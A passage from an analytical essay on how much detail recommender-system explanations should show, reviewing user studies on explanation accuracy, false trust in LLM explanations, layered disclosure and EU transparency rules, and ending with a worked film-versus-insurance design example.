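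The effect of empty detail is the hardest to detect because it requires comparing the effect of length between two kinds of content. With a standard deviation of 0.85 and 80% power, detecting a difference of 0.25 points requires about 363 people for each combination of length and content, or about 2,900 in all. If only a difference of at least 0.5 points would change the design, about 725 people would be enough, slightly fewer than Feng and colleagues had.

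## Does higher trust mean better choices?

An explanation can make people trust a recommender more, or think better of its suggestions, without helping them choose well. In *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026), 31% of participants said they would buy a product after reading unranked customer reviews. The share rose to 59% when an algorithm ranked the reviews, and to 76% when people read a personalized summary instead. Since presentation doesn't change the product itself, the summaries may have helped people recognize products that suited them, or they may have made everything sound attractive. A stated intention to buy doesn't show which. The standard questionnaires on trust and perceived quality have the same limitation.

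### Rating an item before and after trying it

In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney proposed the more direct before-and-after test that Tintarev and Masthoff later used to measure effectiveness. For each item, it comes down to one subtraction:

error = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

A positive error means that the explanation oversold the item, and a negative error means that it undersold it.

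Averaging these errors can be misleading. Suppose Dana, the user of the invented film service, and a friend with the same tastes rate four films from 1 to 7. Dana sees the short reasons and her friend sees the detailed matches.

| Film | Both, after watching | Dana, from the short reason | Dana's error | Friend, from the detailed match | Friend's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | −2 | 7 | +1 |
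| B | 5 | 3 | −2 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | +2 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | +2 | 3 | +1 |
| Average error | | | 0 | | +1 |
| Average size of error, ignoring the sign | | | 2 | | 1 |

Dana's errors average zero only because they cancel out. She expected to like film C most but ended up giving it a 3. The detailed matches led her friend to overrate every film by a point, but her friend would still have picked the best one. To catch this problem, Bilgic and Mooney also checked whether the two sets of ratings were correlated (here, about −0.45 for Dana and 1 for her friend). Tintarev and Masthoff averaged the size of the errors, ignoring the sign.

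The average size of the errors can also be misleading. Someone who learns nothing from an explanation may give every film a neutral 4. For these four films, that would produce an average error of 1.5, lower than Dana's 2. The average also leaves out people who say they have no opinion. An explanation can therefore seem effective because it gives people too little information to form a strong expectation.

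Overselling may be worse than underselling. In earlier research, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people considered overselling less helpful, and that overselling did more harm for expensive products. A camera shop should therefore look at the direction of the errors as well as their size.

### Personalized explanations of films and cameras

Tintarev and Masthoff used this measure in four experiments, published in 2012, with 174 people in total. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation:

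- **Popularity:** whether a film was on a list of top films, or a bar chart of customers' ratings of a camera.
- **Features:** facts such as a film's genre or a camera's price, without regard to the person's preferences.
- **Personalized features:** facts that the person had said were important, such as a favorite actor.

The researchers picked the items at random, so the explanations could be discouraging. One explanation was that the film belonged to a genre the person didn't want to watch. The table shows the average size of the error and how good people thought the explanation was when they first saw it, both on seven-point scales.

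| Experiment | Error: popularity | Error: features | Error: personalized | Liked: popularity | Liked: features | Liked: personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (46 people) | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films again (33) | — | 0.96 | 1.33 | — | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras (47) | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films (48) | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

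In the first three experiments, people liked the personalized explanations best but judged items less accurately with them than with plain features. Perhaps a favorite actor's name raised their expectations of a film in which the actor had only a minor role.

Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalization was "in most cases clearly detrimental" to effectiveness. This seems too strong, because personalized features were significantly less effective than plain ones only for cameras, and were slightly more effective for short films.

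Even the camera result depends on how one counts the cases where people had no opinion. People declined to rate 16.7% of the cameras after reading plain features, but only 1.6% after reading personalized ones. If each missing rating counts as an error of 3, the largest error a neutral rating could produce, the average error is about 1.45 for plain features and 1.90 for personalized ones, so plain features still do better. If each counts as the maximum error of 6, both averages are about 1.95.

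Participants in the first three experiments also didn't try the products. They read Amazon reviews instead, and 88% of the camera reviews were positive. Every group rated the cameras higher after reading the reviews, so on average the explanations had undersold them. A large error might therefore mean only that someone expected less than Amazon's customers reported.

In the fourth experiment, people watched up to three short films, such as *The Wrong Trousers*. The popularity explanations now produced the smallest errors, though people liked them least and still had no opinion of the film 29% of the time. Many of the ratings they did give were near the middle of the scale, which helps keep errors small. The personalized explanations often named actors and directors people had never heard of. But explanations of all kinds helped people form an opinion. On average, 36% couldn't rate a film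 from its title alone, compared with 16% after an explanation.

These explanations were all very short, so the experiments don't show whether more detail helps people judge items better. Nobody seems to have repeated them since 2025 with people trying the items. The closest recent comparison is Zhong and Negre's 2024 film experiment, in which people gave their second rating after viewing the film's full details rather than after watching the film.

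Most researchers now ask people whether they feel informed. In *From latent factors to language*, one statement about effectiveness included the words "I feel I can make an informed decision". *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) compared one-sided with two-sided explanations of films, but told participants to ignore whether the film suited them. Such instructions may not work, since Feng and colleagues found in interviews that many people judged the film and the explanation together. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) at least tests comprehension separately from acceptance and doesn't treat acceptance as evidence of a better decision.

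### Recommendations can change what people enjoy

The before-and-after measure is valid only if the second rating shows what a person really thinks of the item, but a recommendation can influence that rating too. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people listened to ten-second excerpts of songs they had already rated. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted whether they would like it.

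A "dislike" prediction lowered people's ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a "like" prediction raised their ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55 points. In one analysis, "dislike" predictions had a stronger effect when they came from an accurate recommender, which people also trusted more.

A persuasive explanation looks more informative than it is when it also raises the rating people give after watching. Suppose an explanation leads Dana to expect a 6 from a film that she would otherwise have given a 4, and her high hopes raise her final rating to 4.5. The difference between her expected and final ratings is then 1.5 instead of 2. Researchers could correct for this by having another group watch the film without any explanation. Still, Dana did enjoy the film a little more, so it's hard to say that her 4.5 is wrong.

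### Accepting an AI's wrong answers

This difficulty doesn't arise with exam problems, because they have correct answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

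There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the AI's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
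|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgments. False trust was also highest in the group with no explanation, and most of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

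People accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers when they saw only the case in favor, compared with 46.9% when they also saw the case against (p = 0.017). This is the clearest difference, but it would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing the two-sided version with all four others. The two-sided version could also be twice as long, with up to 250 words for each side, so more text may have made people more careful.

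People were poor judges of how well the explanations worked. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. A language model had written that argument after the AI answered, without access to the AI's reasoning. People found the full reasoning helpful least often, at 57%.

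Some of this should carry over to films. Dana can't check a suggestion before watching it, just as the participants couldn't check the physics, and an explanation that lists only a film's attractions gives her no reason to skip it. But she knows her own tastes far better than the participants knew physics, so "It has a heist plot, but half of it is a love story" may be all she needs to decide. The arguments against the exam answers were much less useful, since many only listed mistakes that someone might have made.

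### Trusting the clearer answer

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports a study in which 21 people compared pairs of AI-written answers and said which they trusted more. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant documents and covered the question well. The weaker one covered only one aspect of the question or came from the language model's memory alone. After the first choice, participants saw the same pair with truthful explanations of each answer's sources or coverage, and chose again.

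Without explanations, participants trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. With explanations, they did so in 165. Participants could also say that they trusted both answers equally, so they didn't necessarily trust the weaker answer more in the other 216 comparisons without explanations. They did in at least 69 of them, because explanations made them switch from the weaker answer to the better one 69 times.

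People often defended the weaker answer as clearer or easier to act on. Specific examples also made answers seem more trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate. Detailed explanations in recommenders can likewise keep users from noticing weak evidence.

The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary explanations help. In some of the experiment's explanations, participants read that an answer had "no traceable origin", which few shops would say about their own recommendations. Even then, people failed to choose the better answer in 45% of the comparisons. Six participants made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results depend heavily on them.

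The results may apply least to questions of taste. One question was about the best Marvel film, and participants tended to dismiss sources when a question was subjective. Someone who prefers a clear answer about Marvel films to a well-sourced one isn't obviously wrong. For a personal recommendation, evidence about the user would be more useful. Dana might reasonably trust a suggestion less if the service told her that it had a record of her finishing only two films.

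### Warning people about a system's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings with 418 people in the UK. Each person evaluated 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer in photos. Every prediction came with a cancer score, a reliability score and an image highlighting the areas that influenced the AI most. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's prediction a lot.

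The group that received the warning trusted the predictions more than the group with the least information, at about 0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The warning may not have caused this, because the warned group had also seen example predictions, which the group with the least information hadn't. A third group saw the examples without the warning, and its trust was about 0.02 lower than the warned group's, a difference that could easily be chance.

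Ventura and colleagues expected the warning to bring trust closer to the AI's real performance. The evidence is mixed, since the warned group's calibration differed significantly from that of the least-informed group on only three of six measures of performance. A general questionnaire about trust in the AI showed no reliable effect once the researchers accounted for individual differences, such as how readily people trust AI.

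The researchers also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. On average, the set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introductory information added about 3%. But part of the 31% comes from how calibration is calculated, because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. If everyone had rated their trust at 0.70, they would have been perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and off by 0.10 on a set where it was right 60% of the time. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

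There was no evidence that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were correct. In the music experiment, people heard each song immediately after the prediction. They trusted the recommender that was right 80% of the time most, followed by the one that was right 50% of the time and then the one that was right 20% of the time. These differences were already present after ten songs, without any explanations.

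People can learn how far to trust a recommender more easily in matters of taste than in medicine, because they usually find out whether they like something. A few evenings of suggestions can teach a film viewer this, so a warning about the recommender's limits might matter most before the first one. Most people choose cameras or apartments too rarely to learn this way. Film viewers also don't find out which of the films they turned down were good.

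### When is persuasion legitimate?

If a recommender chooses well, persuading people to accept its suggestions helps them. Tintarev and Masthoff partly agree, saying that positively slanted explanations may suit items the user is likely to enjoy. Their experiments used random items, so participants needed to be told about bad matches, but a good recommender's top suggestions should include few of those.

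The exam experiment gives a rough idea of how good a system has to be. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, and assume that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. The share of correct judgments would then be:

argument for the answer: 0.740 × p + 0.420 × (1 − p)

arguments for and against: 0.677 × p + 0.531 × (1 − p)

The one-sided and two-sided arguments lead to equally many correct judgments when the AI is right about 64% of the time (p ≈ 0.64). If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would judge correctly in 71% of cases with the one-sided argument and 66% with the two-sided one. These figures are only illustrative, because the difference in how often the two groups accepted right answers could be due to chance.

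The calculation also weights both kinds of mistake equally. Dana loses little by skipping a good film if there is another one below it on the list, while a bad camera could cost her several hundred euros. If accepting a bad suggestion is five times as bad as rejecting a good one, the system has to be right about 90% of the time before the one-sided argument becomes the better choice.

The argument for persuasion fails if a company doesn't know how good its recommendations are for a particular user. It can't rely on users to catch its mistakes, because explanations can persuade people to accept recommendations even when the explanations aren't factual, as Wardatzky and colleagues note from earlier research. A company also profits from a sale whether or not the product suits the customer, so it has a reason to overestimate its own recommender.

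*Measuring What Matters* (2026) proposes a check for AI systems that help people find a home. The company would compare how often buyers act on a recommendation with how well the homes turn out to match their needs after a visit. High acceptance followed by low satisfaction would suggest that buyers rely on the system too much. The paper offers no data on how well this works. A film service could easily run the same check using ratings after viewing, but it would miss cases where Dana enjoys a fairly good film and never learns that the explanation led her not to look for a better one.

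## How should a designer decide how much to show?

No single explanation length was best across the experiments, but a designer doesn't have to choose just one. A recommender can show everyone the same short reason, let people open more detail, adapt the detail to each person, or add detail only when something seems to have gone wrong.

| Policy | Main benefit | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
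| One fixed short reason | Everyone can see it, and it takes seconds to read | People who want to check the recommendation can't | A specific reason can do better than none, but little is known about the best length |
| Layers that people open on demand | People choose how much to read | Many people never open them | One experiment with 170 people and several smaller studies |
| Detail adapted to the user | Nobody has to ask for it | The system needs more personal data and may guess wrong | Small studies with conflicting results |
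| Detail after a surprise or rejection | People get an explanation when they are likely to want one | People who accept a bad recommendation get nothing extra | Mostly indirect |

### One short reason for everyone

People are more likely to read a short reason than a long one. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which proposes design principles for AI explanations, reports that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". A designer should therefore put the system's main reason in the first sentence, followed immediately by any drawback serious enough to change the user's decision.

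A short reason works best for people who can judge the recommendation for themselves. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, participants who knew the answer to a problem judged the AI very accurately with only a summary of its reasoning. Those who were unsure seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw such a summary. These subgroups were small, but the pattern is plausible. Most people know whether they like heist films, so one sentence can be enough to help them choose a film, but few can tell from one sentence whether an insurance policy suits them.

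### Layers that people open themselves

Guesmi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 students and researchers who had used a version of RIMA that recommends scientific papers. The basic level of explanation showed users their five main interests and how closely a paper matched them, and a "What-if?" button let users change those interests. A "Why?" button opened the intermediate level, which compared the paper's keywords with the user's interests. A "How?" button opened the advanced level, a flowchart of the algorithm illustrated with the user's own data instead of the generic example in the earlier version.

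| Number of people who chose each level | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sense of transparency | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Best sense of trust | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Enough to decide whether a paper is relevant | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Most people did not prefer to make decisions with the level that made the system seem most transparent. Most said they would open the flowchart at least once but not often, which is a good reason to offer it on request. If a recommender can have only one level, Guesmi and colleagues suggest the intermediate one.

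They also conclude that letting people choose the level can improve transparency and trust. This is plausible, and everyone they interviewed wanted to keep the choice, but the study didn't test a version without the choice. Participants had also watched a video about the explanations and looked at all three levels as instructed, so their answers don't show how many people would open the layers unprompted.

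Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler recorded how often people clicked for more explanation in an experiment on hotels. Every participant could click "More on why recommended" to see a summary of other guests' opinions. Half of them could then click further, for example to read what guests had reported about the rooms. Trust averaged 4.05 out of 5 with these extra options and 3.86 without them (p = 0.033). Ratings of the explanations were also higher with the options (4.17 versus 3.92), but perceived transparency was almost the same (4.08 versus 4.02).

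Only 48% of the people who had the extra options used any of them. If the whole gain in trust came from these people, their trust rose by about 0.4 points on average (0.19 / 0.48). The buttons may also have reassured people who never clicked them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also can't separate the effect of control from the effect of detail, because the group with more buttons could also see more information.

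A low opening rate doesn't necessarily mean that people aren't interested. When the explanation was a table, 56% of people used the option to see what guests had reported, compared with 50% for a bar chart and only 4% for text. Labels matter too. People who tested early designs for Guesmi and colleagues asked for "How?" instead of "More", because "More" didn't tell them what they would get. A button can also cancel the benefit of detail, as it seems to have done in the car insurance experiment by Nizette and colleagues.

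People may also overestimate how much they will like detail. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people try two versions of their emotion meter, one with only an overall score and one that also colored each word. Before using them, people expected the version with colored words to be slightly more accurate (4.57 compared with 4.24). Afterwards, half preferred each version, and trust didn't differ significantly. Thirteen people said the colors were distracting, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire didn't differ between the versions.

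Some people preferred the plain meter because they misunderstood it. About a quarter of those who chose it thought it analyzed the whole text in context, but both versions only added up scores for individual words.

After a second study with 12 students, Springer and Whittaker proposed "progressive disclosure", in which each press of a button reveals a little more. The emotion meter would first show only its score. The first press would add a sentence about how it calculated the score, the second the few words that mattered most, and further presses the remaining words and details of the model. One student in the study had pressed the button for the colored words, then tried to press it again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". The researchers didn't test the full set of layers.

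They also suggest that simple feedback at first can help by hiding possible errors. This can protect trust in an accurate system from details that only look wrong. For example, the meter treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which fits research on mood and language, but users took it for a mistake. However, hiding errors on purpose is risky because it protects trust in a bad system just as well.

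A more recent experiment tested layers directly by randomly assigning 32 people to see a summary or a detailed account of the data behind a real-estate recommender, either all at once or in steps (project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, 2026). *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports that the detailed version increased perceived trust and understanding, and that people preferred it even though it took more mental effort. Revealing the information in steps didn't reduce the effort, but people felt that they learned more.

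Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should include detail rather than minimize it. Their study had only about eight people per version, too few to settle this, and people looking at homes have more reason to read explanations than people choosing a film. The result does suggest that splitting a difficult explanation into layers won't make it easy, so designers still have to write each layer clearly.

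### One item, the whole system or both?

Layers can explain either one recommendation or how the system works in general. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues compared the two in a recommender of computer science papers. The recommender explained a single paper with two to four terms, such as "fake news". It explained the whole feed by listing the 80 terms that most influenced it, and users could raise or lower the importance of each.

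In the first comparison, of 30 researchers, those who had both explanations felt better able to say how the system should improve than those with only the general one (p = 0.015) or only the single-paper one (p = 0.030). Neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in a second study of 30 people, although that study used a slightly different question and participants couldn't choose their own topics.

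The second study also tested whether explanations helped people recognize bad recommendations. Participants judged six papers, half of them irrelevant, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how accurately they judged them. On one of the two topics, people who saw both explanations took longer than people who saw either one alone. Radensky and colleagues hadn't planned to test speed, and a follow-up study didn't confirm the result.

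Adding a second explanation may also draw attention away from the first. In the second study, people opened single-paper explanations 9.3 times on average when those were the only explanations available, but 2.7 times when they also had the general explanation. Part of the difference could come from the layout, since only the first group could open all the single-paper explanations with one click.

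*When recommendations are explainable* gives somewhat stronger support for combining the two, because people trusted the recommender more with both than with neither. A designer can combine them without showing both beside every item, by putting a specific reason beside each item and linking to one general explanation for the whole service. This takes little effort, and people who have read the general explanation once don't have to scroll past it again.

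### Detail that changes with the person or the moment

Research on user traits hasn't produced a reliable rule for choosing the level of detail automatically, though doing so would save people a click. The interviews by Guesmi and colleagues suggest that even technical expertise is a poor guide to how much detail someone wants. Some people who knew how recommenders work skipped the explanation of the algorithm because they felt they already understood it. Another found it too basic, and others asked for the formulas. One participant with no knowledge of programming was happy with the basic level, while others without a technical background wanted the technical terms explained.

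To adapt to traits, a recommender would also have to give people a questionnaire or infer their personality from their behavior, and some people would mind that intrusion more than an extra button. A simpler option is to remember which explanations people open. If Dana opens the detailed match for three films in a row, the film service can show it already open for the fourth and let her close it. This needs only a record of her clicks. But the service shouldn't assume that people who never open an explanation don't want one, because they may not have noticed the button.

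The other option is to vary the detail with the situation. Four of the 14 people interviewed said they would open "Why?" when a recommendation seemed irrelevant. Good recommendations can also make people curious. In the first study by Radensky and colleagues, two people found single-paper explanations useful for interesting papers they hadn't expected. Springer and Whittaker argue that people are content with a rough idea of how a system works until it does something strange.

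The system can't easily detect surprise, though. Dana might skip a film because she dislikes it, has seen it or wants to go to bed. A click on "Not interested" is a much clearer signal, but a long defense of a film she has just rejected would probably annoy her. A more useful response would be "We suggested this partly because you finished this romance. Should we ignore it?" She could then exclude the film she watched for her friend's sake.

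Designers can't rely only on explaining more when a user signals a problem, because people who trust a bad recommendation would get no extra help. Someone who buys the wrong insurance, believing it is right, doesn't click "Not interested". Any fact that could change the decision therefore has to appear before the person decides, whether or not anything seems wrong.

### Keeping language models short and truthful

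Designers used to need a template or a new chart for each kind of explanation. A language model can now write a paragraph for every item with almost no extra work, so designers may be tempted to show too much. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024) reviewed research from the two years after ChatGPT's launch and found only six relevant papers among 232. Said warns that detailed explanations can overwhelm users, especially on specialized subjects, and recommends filtering and summarizing them.

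The evidence for this warning was limited. Said cites a study by Hendrawan and colleagues in which 23 people used a system for finding academic advisors. They used explanations of single topics more often than explanations of how topics were related, and their satisfaction was mixed. That could mean the longer connections were too much, or just less useful.

Truthfulness is a more serious problem than length. Said points out that language models usually justify a recommendation instead of describing how the system produced it. These justifications can be false however short they are. Said suggests combining language models with traditional explanation methods, which analyze the recommender itself.

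Wardatzky and colleagues used a language model to write explanations for film recommendations. They asked for as much detail as possible in no more than one short paragraph, but the length still varied widely between prompts. When the prompt contained both the recommender's actual reason and the user's viewing history, the model did not use the history. They recommend keeping prompts short and checking the facts, since neither people nor language models reliably notice false statements.

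A designer could limit the length and keep the true reason by dividing the work into four steps:

1. The recommender records how much each feature contributed to the match.
2. An ordinary program selects the largest contributions until they account for at least half of the score.
3. The language model turns only those features into a sentence, with a limit of, say, 20 words.
4. Another program checks every name and number against the record, and uses a fixed template if anything doesn't match.

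In Dana's match with *The Salt Harbour*, the heist plot contributes 4 of the 8 points (2×2), and dry humor and romance contribute 2 each. The program would select only the heist plot, and the explanation could be "Because you like heist films." This explanation is sound but incomplete, so a button can show the other two reasons. The method works less well for a neural network, because the contributions are estimates and may be wrong.

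### What platforms owe their users

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

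Platforms must also describe any options for changing these parameters. If they offer several ways of ordering recommendations, they must let people switch at any time, directly from the part of the site where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to services that publish other people's content or offers, such as social networks and marketplaces. It doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own stock, and most small companies are exempt. It doesn't require an explanation beside each item or set a minimum length, so a platform can comply with one general explanation that few users will read.

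Some enforcement has involved these duties. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on recommender transparency. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to choose a feed without profiling, and to remember their choice. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for other violations, including misleading verification badges.

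Platforms can do more than the minimum to make this information useful. *User Insights into Recommendation Algorithm Reporting* (2022), by the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, explored four alternative forms of transparency report, including one on how the recommendation algorithm works, one on the platform's inferences, and one on how data moves on and off the platform.

Companies should judge the disclosures they owe users differently from those they add to win trust. A company can drop an optional chart if a test shows that it doesn't help anyone, but it must keep the recommender's main parameters in its terms even if customers trust the site less after reading about them. That loss of trust may be the right response if, for instance, customers learn that sellers can pay for a higher position.

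### A film and an insurance policy

Suppose a shop rents out the film *The Salt Harbour* for €4 and sells home insurance for €240 a year. It recommends both to Dana, who rents an apartment and owns a €1,500 bicycle. The explanation for the film should help her decide quickly whether she'll enjoy it, and the explanation for the insurance should help her notice if the policy doesn't suit her. Neither should aim simply to make her buy.

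The shop can estimate how much reading each purchase justifies. At 240 words a minute, 100 extra words take 25 seconds, which costs a reader about 8 cents if an hour of her time is worth €12. If a bad choice wastes the whole price, the extra text is worth reading when:

share of readers it saves from a bad choice > cost of reading / price

The text is worth showing if it saves at least 1 in 48 readers from a bad choice of film, or 1 in 2,880 from a bad choice of insurance. These figures are rough, and a bad policy could cost Dana far more than €240 if someone steals her bicycle. But the gap between them is why the shop should show everyone more text for insurance than for a film.

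| Layer | Film | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible | "Because you like heist films. Half of this one is a love story." | "We suggest this policy because you rent and own a €1,500 bicycle. It pays up to €1,000 for a bicycle stolen outside your home, so yours would not be fully covered. We earn a commission if you buy it." |
| After one click | The films behind the suggestion, each with a button to ignore it | The answers behind the suggestion, the main exclusions and two alternatives with prices |
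| After two clicks | How the shop matches films to viewers | How the shop ranks policies, including any effect of commission |
| After a rejection | An offer to ignore one of the films | A question about whether the problem was the price or the cover |

The visible text is 13 words for the film and 39 for the insurance, and both mention a drawback. The shop could have found the bicycle in her order history, but it asks her instead, because using the history might seem intrusive.

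The law also treats the two products differently. If the shop is a marketplace and isn't small enough to be exempt, Article 27 requires it to describe the main parameters in its terms. The shop may not have to explain why it recommended the film. But if it advises a customer on insurance, the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive requires it to explain why a particular policy would best meet her needs.

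To test the film explanations, the shop could randomly show people either the short reason alone or the same reason with the detailed match already open. Everyone would rate how much they expected to like the film, watch it for free, and then rate it again. The film has to be free because the explanation would otherwise affect who watched it. The shop would then compare the average size of the gap between each person's two ratings across the groups. To detect a difference of 0.25 points between the groups with 80% power, assuming a standard deviation of 0.85, it would need about 182 people per group.

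For insurance, the main question is whether people notice the €1,000 limit. Testing this on real customers could leave some with the wrong policy, so the shop could instead pay participants to choose policies for invented households, with a bonus for good choices. One group would see the limit immediately, and the other would have to click to see it.

Suppose 70% of people reject an unsuitable policy after seeing the limit, compared with 30% of those who don't see it. If 48% open the explanation, as in the hotel experiment, about 49% of the group with the button would reject the policy (0.48 × 70% + 0.52 × 30%). The shop would need about 84 people per group to detect a difference this large. The test should also include suitable policies, because a warning that makes people reject every policy doesn't help them choose.

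Before the test, the shop should decide which results would change its design. If opening the detailed match doesn't reduce errors about films, the match can stay behind a button. If the visible limit helps people reject unsuitable policies without putting them off suitable ones, the shop should leave the limit where it is, even if trust and sales fall.
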